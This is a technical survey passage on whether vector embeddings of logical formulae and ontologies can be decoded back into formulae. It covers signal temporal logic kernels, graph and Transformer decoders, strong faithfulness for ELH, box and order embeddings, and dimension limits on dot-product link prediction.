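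The kernel multiplies the robustness values of two formulae on each signal $\xi$ and averages over a probability distribution $\mu_0$ of signals:

$$k(\varphi,\psi) = \int \rho(\varphi,\xi)\,\rho(\psi,\xi)\,d\mu_0(\xi).$$

Bortolussi and colleagues estimate this average from 10,000 random signals and then rescale it. Their distribution favours simple signals, which vary little and seldom change direction, with values typically between −3 and 3. On such signals, "x ≥ 10" and "x ≥ 10,000,000" are both false. To stop extreme values from dominating, Bortolussi and colleagues also use the function tanh to squash the robustness of each basic comparison into the range from −1 to 1. At x = 3, the two formulae then have robustness of about −0.999998 and −1, so they get almost the same vector although they are far from equivalent.

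Saveri, Nenzi and colleagues (2024), in *stl2vec*, acknowledge that the kernel treats formulae as essentially equivalent if they differ only on a few complicated signals. One can change the distribution of signals to suit an application, but whichever distribution is chosen determines which differences count. They also compressed the kernel vectors of 1,000 random three-variable formulae to 13 numbers and kept over 98% of the variance, but two formulae can still differ in meaning through a detail in the discarded variance.

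### Rebuilding the tree

Exact recovery becomes possible again if the code also records how the formula is written. Saveri and Bortolussi's LogicG-VAE takes a propositional formula as a *syntax tree*, with "and", "or" and "not" at the branching points and variables at the tips. A graph neural network passes information along the branches in both directions and produces a probability distribution over vectors. The decoder takes a vector sampled from this distribution and rebuilds the tree one node at a time.

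Saveri and Bortolussi trained it on 4,000 formulae and tested it on 300 with up to five variables. For each test formula, they sampled ten vectors and decoded each one ten times. In 93.92% of these trials the output tree was identical to the original, and taking the most frequent output for each formula raised this to 95.42%. Without the grammar rules built into the decoder, accuracy fell to 32.53%.

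In a second version, the decoder also receives a 100-number summary of the formula's kernel vector. Exact recovery was somewhat lower, at 87.43%, or 92.45% when the most frequent output was used. Both versions' results are consistent with the equivalence argument, because the encoder reads the tree in each version and gets the formula's wording from it. The kernel vector summary supplies information about the formula's meaning.

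A better test of inverting meaning is to withhold the tree. Saveri and Bortolussi did this by giving the decoder a meaning vector and random vectors from the distribution that the model had learned for that meaning. The average distance from the decoded formulae to the target meaning was 6.3, compared with 18.7 between random formulae. The decoder therefore did much better than chance, but it didn't recover formulae up to equivalence. Formulae decoded from the same meaning had an average kernel value of 0.80 with one another, so they disagreed on about three of the 32 rows in a five-variable truth table. The value would have been 1 if they had all been equivalent to the target.

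Much of the difficulty was deciding which variable goes where. LogicG-VAE learned faster and more accurately when Saveri and Bortolussi removed the variable numbers from the trees. They then trained another network to fill in the numbers, but the resulting formulae still differed from the originals on about 12% of truth-table rows with five variables and 17% with ten.

### Decoding STL from meaning alone

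*Bridging Logic and Learning* tests inversion for STL without giving the decoder any encoding of how the original formula was written. The decoder's input is a list of the formula's kernel values with 1,024 random anchor formulae, or 512 in a smaller version. The decoder is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and it writes out a formula one token at a time, using the list at every step. Its vocabulary has only 35 ordinary tokens, for numbers, operators, brackets and spaces, plus a few control tokens.

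The training set has 78,000 formulae paired with their vectors. The best version was trained on unfiltered random formulae, with trees 2 to 23 levels deep, rather than on sets with a controlled mix of depths. The paper compares it with a simpler method from *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data* (2024), which stores the vectors of millions of formulae and returns the formula whose vector is nearest.

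The test used 3,000 formulae, from 2 to 7 levels deep. The table compares each original formula with its decoded version by the cosine similarity between their robustness values and by their disagreement, the share of signals (trajectories) that satisfy only one of the two.

| Method | Median cosine | Disagreement, best quarter | Median disagreement | Disagreement, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
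| Retrieval | 0.926 | up to 2.3% | 9.1% | at least 48% |
| Decoder, 10 epochs | 0.972 | up to 1.6% | 4.2% | at least 76% |
| Decoder, 20 epochs | 0.985 | up to 0.7% | 2.7% | at least 66% |
| Decoder, 20 epochs, 512 anchors | 0.977 | up to 1.1% | 3.6% | at least 56% |

After 20 epochs, or passes through the training set, the decoder typically made less than a third as many errors as retrieval, so it had clearly learned a good deal about what the vectors mean. But at most about a quarter of its outputs can have been equivalent to the original formulae, because about three quarters disagreed with the original on at least 0.7% of the trajectories, and disagreement on a single trajectory proves that two formulae aren't equivalent. The paper does not report how many outputs were equivalent.

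The worst cases matter if anyone intends to rely on a decoded formula. In the worst 1% of cases, the 20-epoch decoder's output disagreed with the original on at least about 66% of the trajectories, so the negation of the output would have been a better answer. About three quarters of random formulae disagree with the original less than that. Retrieval is less accurate on typical formulae, but its worst 1% of cases start at a lower disagreement, 48%.

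Retrieval also did best on 500 formulae with trees eight levels deep, which were rare in the decoder's training set, although the decoder came close. The decoder did better on 15 formulae from real engineering problems, but these are too few to show much. It also did better on 400 formulae, but these were chosen because retrieval did worst on them, which favours the decoder.

*Bridging Logic and Learning* attributes the shorter, less nested form of the decoded formulae to the training data. Most training formulae are simple, and long and short formulae often have similar vectors, so the decoder learns a bias towards short formulae.

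One of the paper's applications doesn't need the original wording. Given recordings of normal and faulty behaviour, an optimiser searches the vector space for a formula that distinguishes them. The decoder turns each candidate vector into a formula, and the search scores that formula on the recordings, so it matters little whether the decoder inverted the vector faithfully. If a vector lies far from the code of any formula, the decoder is likely to produce invalid output, which the search gives a very low score before moving elsewhere. On four standard datasets, the best formulae had at most three nodes in their trees and classified every test recording correctly. For example, one is true if a measurement eventually reaches 0.1918.

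### Is the distilled encoder "intrinsically invertible"?

Computing kernel vectors is slow, because it means evaluating every formula on thousands of signals. *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* trains a Transformer to imitate the kernel directly from a formula's text. The encoder gives each formula $\varphi_i$ a vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ of length 1, and training minimises

$$\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\big(k(\varphi_i,\varphi_j) - \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j\big)^2,$$

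where $B$ is the number of formulae in a batch and the weights $w_{ij}$ emphasise the pairs with the largest errors. The training and test data together contain 3.3 million formulae, many of them made by rewriting or perturbing simpler ones.

The abstract describes the embeddings as "intrinsically invertible" and the kernel as non-invertible. The training objective gives a reason to doubt this contrast. If two formulae have the same robustness on every signal, their rescaled kernel value is 1. An encoder that matched the kernel perfectly would have to give them the same vector, because two unit vectors with a dot product of 1 are identical. So the more closely the encoder imitates the kernel, the more it loses the wording of the formulae, as the kernel does.

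The trained encoder is imperfect, so its embeddings may keep some of a formula's wording. On about 3,000 pairs of formulae that the paper counts as equivalent, the encoder's average similarity was 0.966, compared with 0.997 for the kernel. Unrelated pairs scored 0.182, and pairs with similar wording but different meanings scored 0.308. The embeddings of equivalent formulae are therefore close but not identical, and the remaining differences could encode wording or be noise.

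Even the kernel's 0.997 is somewhat uncertain, because some pairs labelled equivalent may not be. The paper lists replacing $\varphi$ with "$\varphi$ until $\psi$" as a meaning-preserving rewrite, but the second formula also requires $\psi$ to become true at some point. This generally changes the meaning unless $\psi$ is trivially true.

To test decoding, the paper freezes the encoder and trains a new decoder on its vectors for five epochs, which gives the median cosine similarity of 0.8688 mentioned earlier. The paper also quotes a range of scores for the earlier STL decoder, but the lower figure, 0.926, was the score for retrieval. The decoder's own medians ranged from 0.952 to 0.985. In that earlier experiment, a cosine of 0.862 was at the 95th percentile for random formulae. If the same scale applies here, about one random formula in twenty would match the original as well as the typical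 decoded one.

The short training may explain part of the shortfall. The paper argues that reaching 0.87 so quickly shows how much information the distilled vectors hold, but it reports no decoder trained for five epochs on the original kernel vectors, so we can't tell whether the distilled vectors are easier to invert. They do seem to hold less of the formulas' meaning. A small network that predicted how likely a random signal was to satisfy each formula was off by 0.062 on average with the distilled vectors, compared with 0.023 with the kernel vectors.

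On the web page for *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces*, its first author, Sara Candussio, goes further and writes that the model can reconstruct the original formula. The published measurements don't establish this, because they don't include how often the output matches the original exactly or is logically equivalent to it. For the decoder, they give only medians, so it is unknown how bad the worst outputs are. They support the weaker claim that a decoder can produce a formula with roughly similar behaviour. Testing the stronger claim would require encoding several logically equivalent formulas and checking whether the decoder returns each one as it was originally written.

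### Other logics

Modal logic adds "necessarily" and "possibly" to propositional logic and interprets them in *Kripke models*, which are networks of possible worlds with a list of what is true in each. In *Vector space embeddings of modal logic formulas*, Casavecchia, Paparella and Serrentino (2026) choose a sample of these models and represent each formula as a vector, with a 1 for each model that satisfies it and a 0 for each that doesn't. To simplify a formula, they search a stored list for the shortest one with the same vector. This amounts to decoding up to equivalence on the sample. They note that the method is a heuristic, because a model outside the sample may satisfy only one of the two formulas. They don't measure how often this happens.

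*A Vector Logic for Intensional Formal Semantics* (Quigley, 2026) proves that Kripke-style models embed injectively in vector spaces, so different models get different vectors. This doesn't make it possible to recover a sentence's wording from its meaning in a model.

First-order logic adds "for all" and "there exists", and no program can decide for every pair of its formulae whether the two are equivalent. So no program with exact outputs can compute meaning-based vectors that are the same precisely when the formulae are equivalent, because comparing the vectors would then decide equivalence.

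In *A Study of Continuous Vector Representations for Theorem Proving*, Purgał, Parsert and Kaliszyk (2021) instead encode the text of a formula as a vector of 128 numbers. One small network decodes the top symbol of the formula's syntax tree from this vector, and others extract a vector for each branch. Repeating these steps down the tree recovers the whole formula.

On formulae from a library of test problems for theorem provers, the best version recovered 91.6% exactly, and it was nearly perfect for trees up to five levels deep. On Mizar40, a larger and more varied collection of mathematical statements, the best result was 6.3%, even though that version got 73.8% of the symbols right on average. Exact recovery requires every symbol to be right, so if each had an independent 73.8% chance, a formula with nine symbols would be recovered exactly only about 6% of the time.

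These vectors preserved the wording of the formulae but were also useful for questions about meaning. Another network took the vectors of two formulae from the test-problem library and determined with at least 99.8% accuracy whether the formulae differed only in their variable names.

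## Structure preservation: when the geometry holds exactly what the knowledge base implies

If a vector depends only on a formula's meaning, decoding it can at best recover an equivalent formula. Region embeddings put a whole knowledge base into one space, so the corresponding goal is for the geometry to satisfy everything the knowledge base implies (its deductive closure) and nothing else. The family's number line satisfied both axioms, but it also made every Parent the mother of some Person, which they don't imply.

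### Five properties

An axiom or fact *holds* in an embedding if the points and regions meet its geometric condition, such as one box lying inside another. Bourgaux and colleagues use this idea to define five properties, each of which helps a decoder in its own way:

| Property | Requirement | Use to a decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Only satisfiable (non-contradictory) knowledge bases have embeddings that satisfy them | A successful embedding rules out a contradiction |
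| Completeness | Every satisfiable knowledge base has an embedding that satisfies it | There is always something to decode |
| Entailment closure | Every consequence of the knowledge base holds | If an axiom fails in the geometry, it does not follow |
| Weak faithfulness | Whatever holds is consistent with the knowledge base | If an axiom holds, the knowledge base does not refute it |
| Strong faithfulness | Whatever holds follows from the knowledge base | If an axiom holds, it follows |

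The first two describe a method and the other three describe a single embedding. Bourgaux and colleagues also call a method *able* to be strongly faithful if every satisfiable knowledge base has at least one strongly faithful embedding, and *guaranteed* to be so if the method always produces one. A proof that a strongly faithful embedding exists establishes only the ability, because training may produce a different one.

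Even soundness can fail, for example in ELEm, a trained method that represents both concepts and individuals as balls. Suppose a knowledge base states that nothing is a Unicorn and that Ann is a Unicorn. ELEm can give Ann and Unicorn the same ball of radius zero, which contains no points. The Unicorn ball is then empty and Ann's ball lies inside it, so the embedding satisfies both statements, although they contradict each other.

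Completeness fails for many methods that use *convex* regions, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. Suppose each relation is a convex region of pairs, so that phones(Ann, Bob) holds if Ann's vector followed by Bob's lies in the "phones" region. A knowledge base can consistently state that Ann and Bob phone each other, that each dresses only themselves, and that nobody phones a person they dress. The point halfway between (Ann, Bob) and (Bob, Ann) must lie in the "phones" region. It is also halfway between (Ann, Ann) and (Bob, Bob), so it must lie in the "dresses" region too. But the last rule requires the two regions to be disjoint, so no embedding of this kind can represent the knowledge base.

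Faithfulness is different from injectivity. Two knowledge bases can share a strongly faithful embedding, but only if they are logically equivalent. If one embedding satisfies both and is strongly faithful to both, then every axiom of the first holds in the embedding and so follows from the second, and vice versa. Strong faithfulness therefore gives injectivity up to logical equivalence. The numbering of all knowledge bases is injective even on equivalent ones, because it gives every text its own code, but it has no geometry in which an axiom could hold.

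### A strongly faithful embedding for the logic ELH

Lacerda, Ozaki and Guimarães (2023), in *Strong Faithfulness for ELH Ontology Embeddings*, prove that strongly faithful embeddings exist for ELH. This description logic has "and" and "some", and axioms between relations such as motherOf ⊑ hasChild, but no "not", "or" or "only". Their main theorem covers knowledge bases in a *normal form*, in which every axiom about concepts has one of three shapes:

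$$A_1 \sqcap A_2 \sqsubseteq B, \qquad A \sqsubseteq \exists r.B, \qquad \exists r.A \sqsubseteq B.$$

Every capital letter is a concept name, and A ⊑ B is the case where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the same. Longer axioms need splitting first. For example, with X as a new name, "every Parent has some child who is both a doctor and a lawyer" becomes "every Parent has some child who is an X", "every X is a doctor" and "every X is a lawyer".

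The proof starts from a *model*, which is a collection of elements, the concepts they belong to and the relations between them, chosen so that everything in the knowledge base holds. Most models also satisfy axioms that the knowledge base doesn't imply. If Ann is the only Parent in a model and she is a doctor, then every Parent in that model is a doctor. In a *canonical model*, an axiom holds exactly when it follows from the knowledge base. Lacerda and colleagues construct one by adding anonymous elements to the named individuals. One is a typical Person, who belongs to Person and to whatever other concepts the axioms imply. They add similar elements for every pair of concepts and every description such as "has some child who is a Person". In the family's canonical model, the typical Person is not a Parent, so Person ⊑ Parent fails. The typical Parent has a child but is nobody's mother, so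 the spurious axiom from the number line also fails.

Each element $e$ of the model then gets a vector of zeros and ones. One coordinate per individual records whether $e$ is that individual, one per concept records whether $e$ belongs to it, and one for each pair of a relation and an element records whether $e$ has that relation to that element. The dimension is therefore

$$d = |N_I| + |N_C| + |N_R|\cdot|\Delta|,$$

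where the terms count the individuals, the concepts, the relations and the elements of the model. The region for a concept is the set of its members' vectors. The region for a relation lies in a space of $2d$ dimensions and consists of the vectors of related elements, joined end to end.

Their worked example has six dimensions. In the family's terms, its knowledge base states that every Parent is a Person, that Ann is a Parent, that Bob is a Person and that Ann has child Bob. The model has only two elements:

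| | is Ann | is Bob | Parent | Person | has child Ann | has child Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The region for Parent contains only Ann's vector, and the region for Person contains both vectors, so Parent ⊑ Person holds and its converse fails. Lacerda and colleagues call this embedding strongly faithful to the axioms, but that is true only for axioms that don't mention hasChild. Ann is the only Parent here and has a child who is a Person, so the embedding also satisfies "every Parent has some child who is a Person", which this smaller knowledge base doesn't imply. The full canonical model avoids this by adding a typical Parent with no recorded child. It also adds nine other anonymous elements, for a total of 12 elements and 16 dimensions. For the original family, with its three relations, the same construction gives 19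 elements and 62 dimensions.

### Filling in the regions

Each of these regions is a set of scattered points, while trained methods use solid shapes such as boxes. Lacerda and colleagues therefore replace each region with its *convex hull*, the smallest convex region that contains it. This adds infinitely many points, any of which might have made a new axiom hold.

Taking the hull puts no individual into a new concept, because every individual's vector contains only zeros and ones. Each point the hull adds is a weighted average of different vectors from the region. Those vectors differ in some coordinate, and there the average lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the added point can't be an individual's vector. Likewise, if the hull for Parent lies inside the hull for Person, every original Parent vector must already have been a Person vector. For "and", a point in the hulls for both Parent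 and Doctor has a 1 in both concept coordinates, so it can only be an average of elements that belong to both.

With convex regions, one dimension isn't enough. Suppose Ann is a Parent, a Doctor and a Musician, while Bob is only a Parent, Cara only a Doctor and Dan only a Musician. On a line, convex regions are intervals. All three must contain Ann's point, so the interval that reaches furthest left and the one that reaches furthest right together cover the third. The person who should belong only to the third concept therefore also falls into another one.

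If regions don't have to be convex, a one-dimensional embedding is enough for any ELH knowledge base, even one outside the normal form. Lacerda and colleagues give each element of a canonical model its own interval on a line and represent each concept as the union of its members' intervals. This amounts to listing each concept's members, and a concept's region can have as many separate pieces as the concept has members.

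### Decoding by listing and testing

If an embedding is strongly faithful and satisfies every consequence of the knowledge base, decoding needs no training. The decoder needs a kind of codebook that pairs each name with its region or vector. It lists every statement of the chosen form that the names allow, tests each one in the geometry, and returns those that hold.

Lacerda and colleagues give algorithms for running these tests on the binary vectors. To test Parent ⊑ Person, the program checks that every original vector in the Parent region has a 1 in the Person coordinate. To test Parent ⊑ ∃hasChild.Person, it looks, for each Parent vector, for a Person vector that can be appended to it to give a vector in the hasChild region. The convex hulls contain infinitely many points, but the program only needs to check the original vectors, because taking the hulls doesn't change the result of any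 test.

In the family, the names allow 33 facts, 2 inclusions between different concepts, 24 axioms with "some" on one side and 6 inclusions between relations, leaving aside axioms that are true by their form. Of these 65 candidates, seven hold:

- Parent(Ann), Person(Ann), hasChild(Ann, Bob), motherOf(Ann, Bob) and fatherOf(Bob, Cara)
- Parent ⊑ Person and Parent ⊑ ∃hasChild.Person

The knowledge base contained six of these statements. The seventh, Person(Ann), is a consequence, and nothing in the embedding distinguishes it from the rest. A knowledge base that stated it would have the same canonical model and so the same vectors. This kind of decoding therefore returns the consequences in the chosen form, not the original list of axioms. A program could remove redundant statements from the output, but several shortened lists may be possible. For example, if Human and Person are equivalent,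 the list could keep either "every Parent is a Human" or "every Parent is a Person".

The match is also guaranteed only for axioms in the chosen form. The canonical model for the normal form has an element for every pair of concepts but none for triples. If nothing in the knowledge base connects Parent, Doctor and Musician and no individual is all three, then no element is all three either. The geometry then satisfies "whoever is a Parent, a Doctor and a Musician is a Unicorn", which doesn't follow from the knowledge base. A decoder that tested longer axioms in the same embedding would return false ones like this.

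For a model with $n$ elements, Lacerda and colleagues prove that testing one fact takes at most on the order of $d\,n^3$ steps, and testing one inclusion between concepts or relations takes at most on the order of $d\,n^4$. These bounds assume that the program scans a whole region to look up a vector, so a good index would lower them. But $n$ grows with the square of the number of concepts, because every pair of concepts has its own element. An ontology with 10,000 concepts would need 100 million elements for the pairs alone, and there would be a trillion candidate inclusions of the form $A_1 \sqcap A_2 \sqsubseteq B$ to test.

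Building the vectors also requires a reasoner to work out in advance which concepts each element belongs to, so the vectors are in effect a table of the reasoner's answers. The theorem therefore shows that convex geometry can represent exactly the right consequences, but it doesn't show that training would find such an arrangement. Lacerda and colleagues describe their result as the foundation for an implemented method, FaithEL.

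A similar standard exists for neural networks that store knowledge in their connections. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, define a *semantic encoding* as one in which the states that a network settles into give the models of the knowledge base. One of their examples encodes the rules "C if A" and "C if B" and the fact A. If the network starts with A false and B and C true, it settles after two updates with A and C true and B false. As with the canonical model, a reader can't recover the original statements, such as the rule "C if B", from this final state alone. The network's connections retain some of the lost information, since they still contain a path from B to C.

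### An order instead of regions

CatE, a method by Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, represents each concept as a single vector and "is a kind of" as an order on those vectors. One vector is below another if none of its coordinates is larger than the matching coordinate of the other. If Parent is at (1, 2) and Person is at (3, 2), Parent is below Person, so Parent counts as a kind of Person. If Person were at (3, 1), neither would be below the other, so neither would count as a kind of the other.

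CatE handles ALC, a logic with "not", "or" and "only". It collects every concept description in the knowledge base, and all the parts of each, and links them in a network. The node for "Parent and Doctor" links up to Parent and to Doctor, which each link up to "Parent or Doctor". The set containing only Ann gets a node that links up to Parent. The fact hasChild(Ann, Bob) becomes a link from Ann's node to the node for "has Bob as a child". The loss given earlier then pushes linked nodes into this order and unlinked ones out of it.

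The accompanying theorem states that, when the loss is zero, the embedding preserves the lattice, which is the order together with its "and" and "or". The proof shows only that if the network has a link from A up to B, then A's vector is below B's. Decoding requires the converse, that if A's vector is below B's, then A is a kind of B. Zero loss guarantees this only if the margin is positive and training compares every unlinked pair, but under those conditions zero loss may be impossible.

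Suppose the network links Mother to Parent and Parent to Person but has no direct link from Mother to Person. A loss of zero would require Mother to be below Parent and Parent below Person, which puts Mother below Person. But training would treat Mother and Person as an unlinked pair and penalise that arrangement by the full margin. Adding every link that follows from a chain of others before training removes this conflict between the two parts of the loss. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf tried this only on ORE1, the smallest of three ontologies, because training on the larger networks with the extra links took too much computation. They tested how well the embedding ranked the correct concept for an individual, using facts that the ontology implies. With the extra links, the mean rank improved from 37 to 23 and the share of right answers in the top 100 rose from 95.8% to 99.1%, but the share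 in the top ten fell from 50.5% to 38.1%. Even with the conflict removed, the embedding did not come close to exact decoding.

The proof also only partly covers "and" and "or". The vector for "Parent and Doctor" must be below both Parent and Doctor, but nothing makes it the highest such vector. A decoder therefore can't work out where a new combination belongs. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf acknowledge that CatE can't draw inferences about descriptions missing from the network, and for an experiment on proteins they had to add the descriptions they needed beforehand.

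Preserving the order can make an embedding non-injective. If every Human is a Person and every Person is a Human, a loss of zero puts each vector below the other. All their coordinates must then be equal, so the two names share one vector. A decoder can report that the concepts are equivalent, but it cannot tell whether that vector came from "Human" or "Person". The same applies to regions, because two regions that each contain the other are identical. CatE's construction itself creates such pairs, for example by linking "has only Persons as children" in both directions with "does not have any child who is not a Person".

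ELEm has the opposite problem. Bourgaux and colleagues show that its published soundness theorem requires a strictly negative margin, which forces one ball to lie properly inside the other. Two equivalent concepts can't each lie properly inside the other, so the loss can never reach zero for a knowledge base that contains such a pair.

### How trained methods add or lose consequences

Bourgaux and colleagues compared nine region-based methods. Only two could be strongly faithful on axioms for the languages studied, and neither had been implemented. The other seven, all implemented, failed mostly because their geometry could not express a distinction that the logic makes.

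EmEL extends ELEm to axioms between relations. It represents each relation by one translation vector and can relate two relations only by making their vectors equal. An embedding that satisfies motherOf ⊑ hasChild therefore also satisfies hasChild ⊑ motherOf, which implies that everyone with a child, including fathers, is a mother.

A translation also puts all of Ann's children in the same place. Suppose Ann is Female, her children are Bob, who is Male, and Cara, who is Female, and nobody is both Male and Female. Ann's ball, shifted by the hasChild vector, must lie inside both the Male ball and the Female ball. These don't overlap, so Ann's ball has to be empty. An empty ball lies inside every other ball, so Ann is also Male, which contradicts the knowledge base. In this case, ELEm and EmEL are not even weakly faithful.

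ELEm, EmEL and ELBE can't represent some axioms exactly. For example, they replace "nobody is married to an Infant" with the much stronger "there are no Infants".

Box²EL, a later method, gives each relation two boxes, one for the individuals that have the relation and one for the individuals they have it to. It also gives each concept a bump, which shifts the concepts paired with it. A loss of zero requires every bump to be zero, so the embedding no longer records which concepts were paired. "Every DogOwner owns some Dog" and "every CatOwner owns some Cat" place DogOwner and CatOwner in the first box of "owns" and Dog and Cat in the second. The boxes then also satisfy "every DogOwner owns some Cat", which does not follow from the two statements.

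If the bumps are not zero, Box²EL can miss consequences instead. For example, the axiom "whoever has a child who is a Doctor is Proud" implies that Ann is Proud if her child Bob is a Doctor. The condition for the axiom uses Doctor's bump, but the condition for the fact that Bob is Ann's child uses Bob's bump. If the two bumps differ, both conditions can be met while Ann's point lies outside the Proud box. Axioms that chain two relations cause further failures.

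### Axioms as constraints: BoxLitE

Most trained methods add a penalty for every violated axiom and may finish with some penalties above zero. In BoxLitE, which Lourenço and colleagues published in May 2026, the axioms limit which arrangements the program may consider at all. Parent ⊑ Person becomes two inequalities in every dimension:

$$L_{\text{Person}} \le L_{\text{Parent}}, \qquad U_{\text{Parent}} \le U_{\text{Person}},$$

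where $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper corners of the boxes. The facts stay in the objective, which rewards arrangements that put individuals well inside the right boxes.

These constraints make the set of permitted arrangements convex, which means that the average of any two is also permitted. The objective is convex too, so any arrangement that no small change can improve is the best overall. Convexity also limits which axioms the logic can include. For example, $A \sqcap B \sqsubseteq C$ requires $\min(U_A, U_B) \le U_C$. The values (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) for $(U_A, U_B, U_C)$ both meet this condition, but their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0), doesn't. BoxLitE therefore uses DL-Lite$^{\mathcal{H}}$, which doesn't allow "and" on the left of an axiom but does allow axioms such as "no father is a mother".

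BoxLitE represents "not" by giving each concept a second box as its complement. In one dimension, if individuals lie between $-s$ and $s$, the complement of the interval from $L$ to $U$ runs from $-s-L$ to $s-U$. With $s = 4$, the complement of the interval from −4 to −1 runs from 0 to 5. An individual at −0.5 is in neither interval, so its membership is unknown. But the complement of the interval from −1 to 3 runs from −3 to 1. These intervals overlap, so an individual at 0 would both belong and not belong to the concept. To prevent this, BoxLitE reserves a dimension for each concept in which $L + U \le -s$. This rearranges to $-s - L \ge U$, so the complement starts at or above the end of the concept's interval. A small gap built into every box keeps the two intervals from touching.

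Lourenço and colleagues prove that every satisfiable knowledge base in this logic has a weakly faithful BoxLitE embedding that satisfies it. Their construction, which again starts from a canonical model, is in fact strongly faithful. It needs at most

$$|N_C| + |N_R|\,(2 + |N_I| + 2|N_R|)$$

dimensions, or 35 for a knowledge base with as many names as the family's.

The program guarantees something weaker. Every arrangement it may consider satisfies all the axioms and their consequences, even if the search stops early. A decoder can therefore rule out any axiom that fails in the geometry, but an axiom that holds there may not follow from the originals. Weak faithfulness doesn't exclude these extra axioms, because a set of DL-Lite$^{\mathcal{H}}$ axioms without facts stays consistent whatever axioms are added. An arrangement that gives Parent and Person the same box therefore still counts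 as weakly faithful to the axioms. Lourenço and colleagues don't report how many extra axioms hold in their trained embeddings.

They tested the method on four samples of a real family dataset, with axioms about relations such as hasFather and hasMother. The test facts all followed logically from the training facts and the axioms but were absent from the training facts. The test was therefore close to decoding the closure. For comparison, they trained BoxE, the box method that introduced bumps, on the facts alone. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct individual first and in the top ten:

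| Training facts | BoxLitE: first, top ten | BoxE: first, top ten | BoxLitE solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 54.5%, 97.9% | 71.9%, 98.6% | 12 seconds |
| 500 | 35.2%, 90.5% | 33.7%, 60.4% | 13 seconds |
| 1,001 | 28.8%, 70.8% | 82.7%, 99.8% | 17 seconds |
| 3,014 | 24.9%, 76.3% | 44.4%, 92.9% | 26 seconds |

BoxLitE was quick to solve, but it ranked a wrong individual first for about 45% to 75% of the facts its input implied, depending on the sample. BoxE did better on three of the four samples without seeing any axioms. Lourenço and colleagues suggest that their simple search for good settings may explain much of the gap. Two older methods, RotatE and ComplEx, did worse than BoxLitE and BoxE on every sample.

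Oversized boxes are another likely problem, since the constraints allow boxes of almost any size as long as they are nested correctly. When Lourenço and colleagues removed the penalty on the size of the concept boxes and of two of the three boxes for each relation, the top-ten figure on the smallest sample fell from 97.9% to 47.5%. The guarantee for facts applies only without the term that pushes individuals out of concepts to which no fact assigns them. The best overall results used that term, so the published embeddings are guaranteed to satisfy the axioms but not the training facts.

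### Faithful facts or new facts

An embedding that is strongly faithful on facts can't predict anything that a reasoner couldn't derive, so decoding and link prediction conflict completely. Lacerda and colleagues therefore consider this property undesirable in a learned embedding and prove it only for theoretical reasons. Bourgaux and colleagues recommend that methods often aim to be sound, complete, strongly faithful on axioms and only weakly faithful on facts. Such an embedding of the family couldn't make every Person a Parent, but it could place Bob in the Parent region, which seems a sensible guess because he is Cara's father.

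The drawback is that only the axioms can then be decoded reliably. Parent(Bob) would hold in the same way as Parent(Ann), so a reader couldn't tell from the geometry which was a prediction. Anyone who needs the original facts would have to store them separately.

The conflict is less severe if a method predicts by ranking. Strong faithfulness determines only which facts hold, not how close the others come to holding. An embedding could place Bob just outside the Parent region and Cara far outside it, and so rank Parent(Bob) as more plausible than Parent(Cara). BoxLitE's scores would permit this, because they measure how far a point lies outside a box. But the closer Bob's point is to the boundary, the smaller the error needed to move it inside, where Parent(Bob) would be decoded as a fact.

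## Dimension and training: how much of a knowledge base survives

The strongly faithful construction for ELH needs 62 dimensions for a family of three people. Trained embeddings usually have a few hundred dimensions for tens of thousands of individuals. An embedding this small can lose facts either because no vectors of that size would allow every fact to be decoded, or because training fails to find vectors that would.

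### Counting knowledge bases

With $n$ individuals and $m$ relations there are $mn^2$ possible facts, and therefore $2^{mn^2}$ possible sets of facts. Suppose that an embedding gives every individual and every relation $d$ numbers of $b$ bits each. The vectors then contain $bd(n+m)$ bits in total. A decoder that recovers every possible set of facts needs different vectors for each set, so

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{mn^2}{b\,(n+m)} .$$

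This is no obstacle for the family, whose three relations allow only 27 facts. But FB15k-237, a standard extract of Freebase, has 14,541 individuals and 237 relations, which allow about 50 billion facts. With 32-bit numbers, the bound is about 106,000 dimensions.

That figure covers every possible set of facts, including those in which half of the 50 billion are true. FB15k-237 has only about 300,000 facts. There are roughly $2^{5.6\text{ million}}$ sets of that size, and 12 dimensions provide enough bits to tell them apart. So counting alone doesn't rule out recovering a real knowledge base from a small embedding. However, the count places no limit on how the decoder uses the bits, whereas most embedding methods read off facts with a simple formula, which is much more restrictive.

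### A fact table that two dimensions cannot hold

The commonest formula is a dot product. Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, analyse every model that uses one in its last step. Such a model first combines the subject $s$ and the relation $r$ into a query vector $\mathbf{h}_{s,r}$, perhaps with a large neural network. It then scores each possible answer $o$ by $\mathbf{h}_{s,r}\cdot\mathbf{e}_o$. Suppose that a positive score means "true" and a negative score means "false". Here are four queries about the family, with the signs that the scores should have:

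| Query | Ann | Bob | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has Cara as a mother? | − | − | − |
| Who is Bob's mother? | + | − | − |
| Who has Ann as a mother? | − | + | − |
| Who has Bob as a father? | − | − | + |

No two-dimensional vectors $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ for Ann, Bob and Cara can reproduce this table. Any three vectors in a plane satisfy $\alpha\mathbf{a}+\beta\mathbf{b}+\gamma\mathbf{c}=0$ for some numbers that are not all zero. Every query vector $\mathbf{h}$ must then satisfy

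$$\alpha(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{a})+\beta(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{b})+\gamma(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{c})=0 .$$

If $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have the same sign, the top row breaks this equation, because all three scores are negative and the terms can't cancel. If one of them, say $\alpha$, has the opposite sign to the others, the row in which only Ann has a plus breaks it in the same way. (A zero can count as either sign.) A more powerful network for computing $\mathbf{h}$ would not help, because the argument holds for any query vector.

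Three dimensions are enough, because Ann, Bob and Cara can each have a separate axis and each row of the table can be a query vector, with 1 for plus and −1 for minus.

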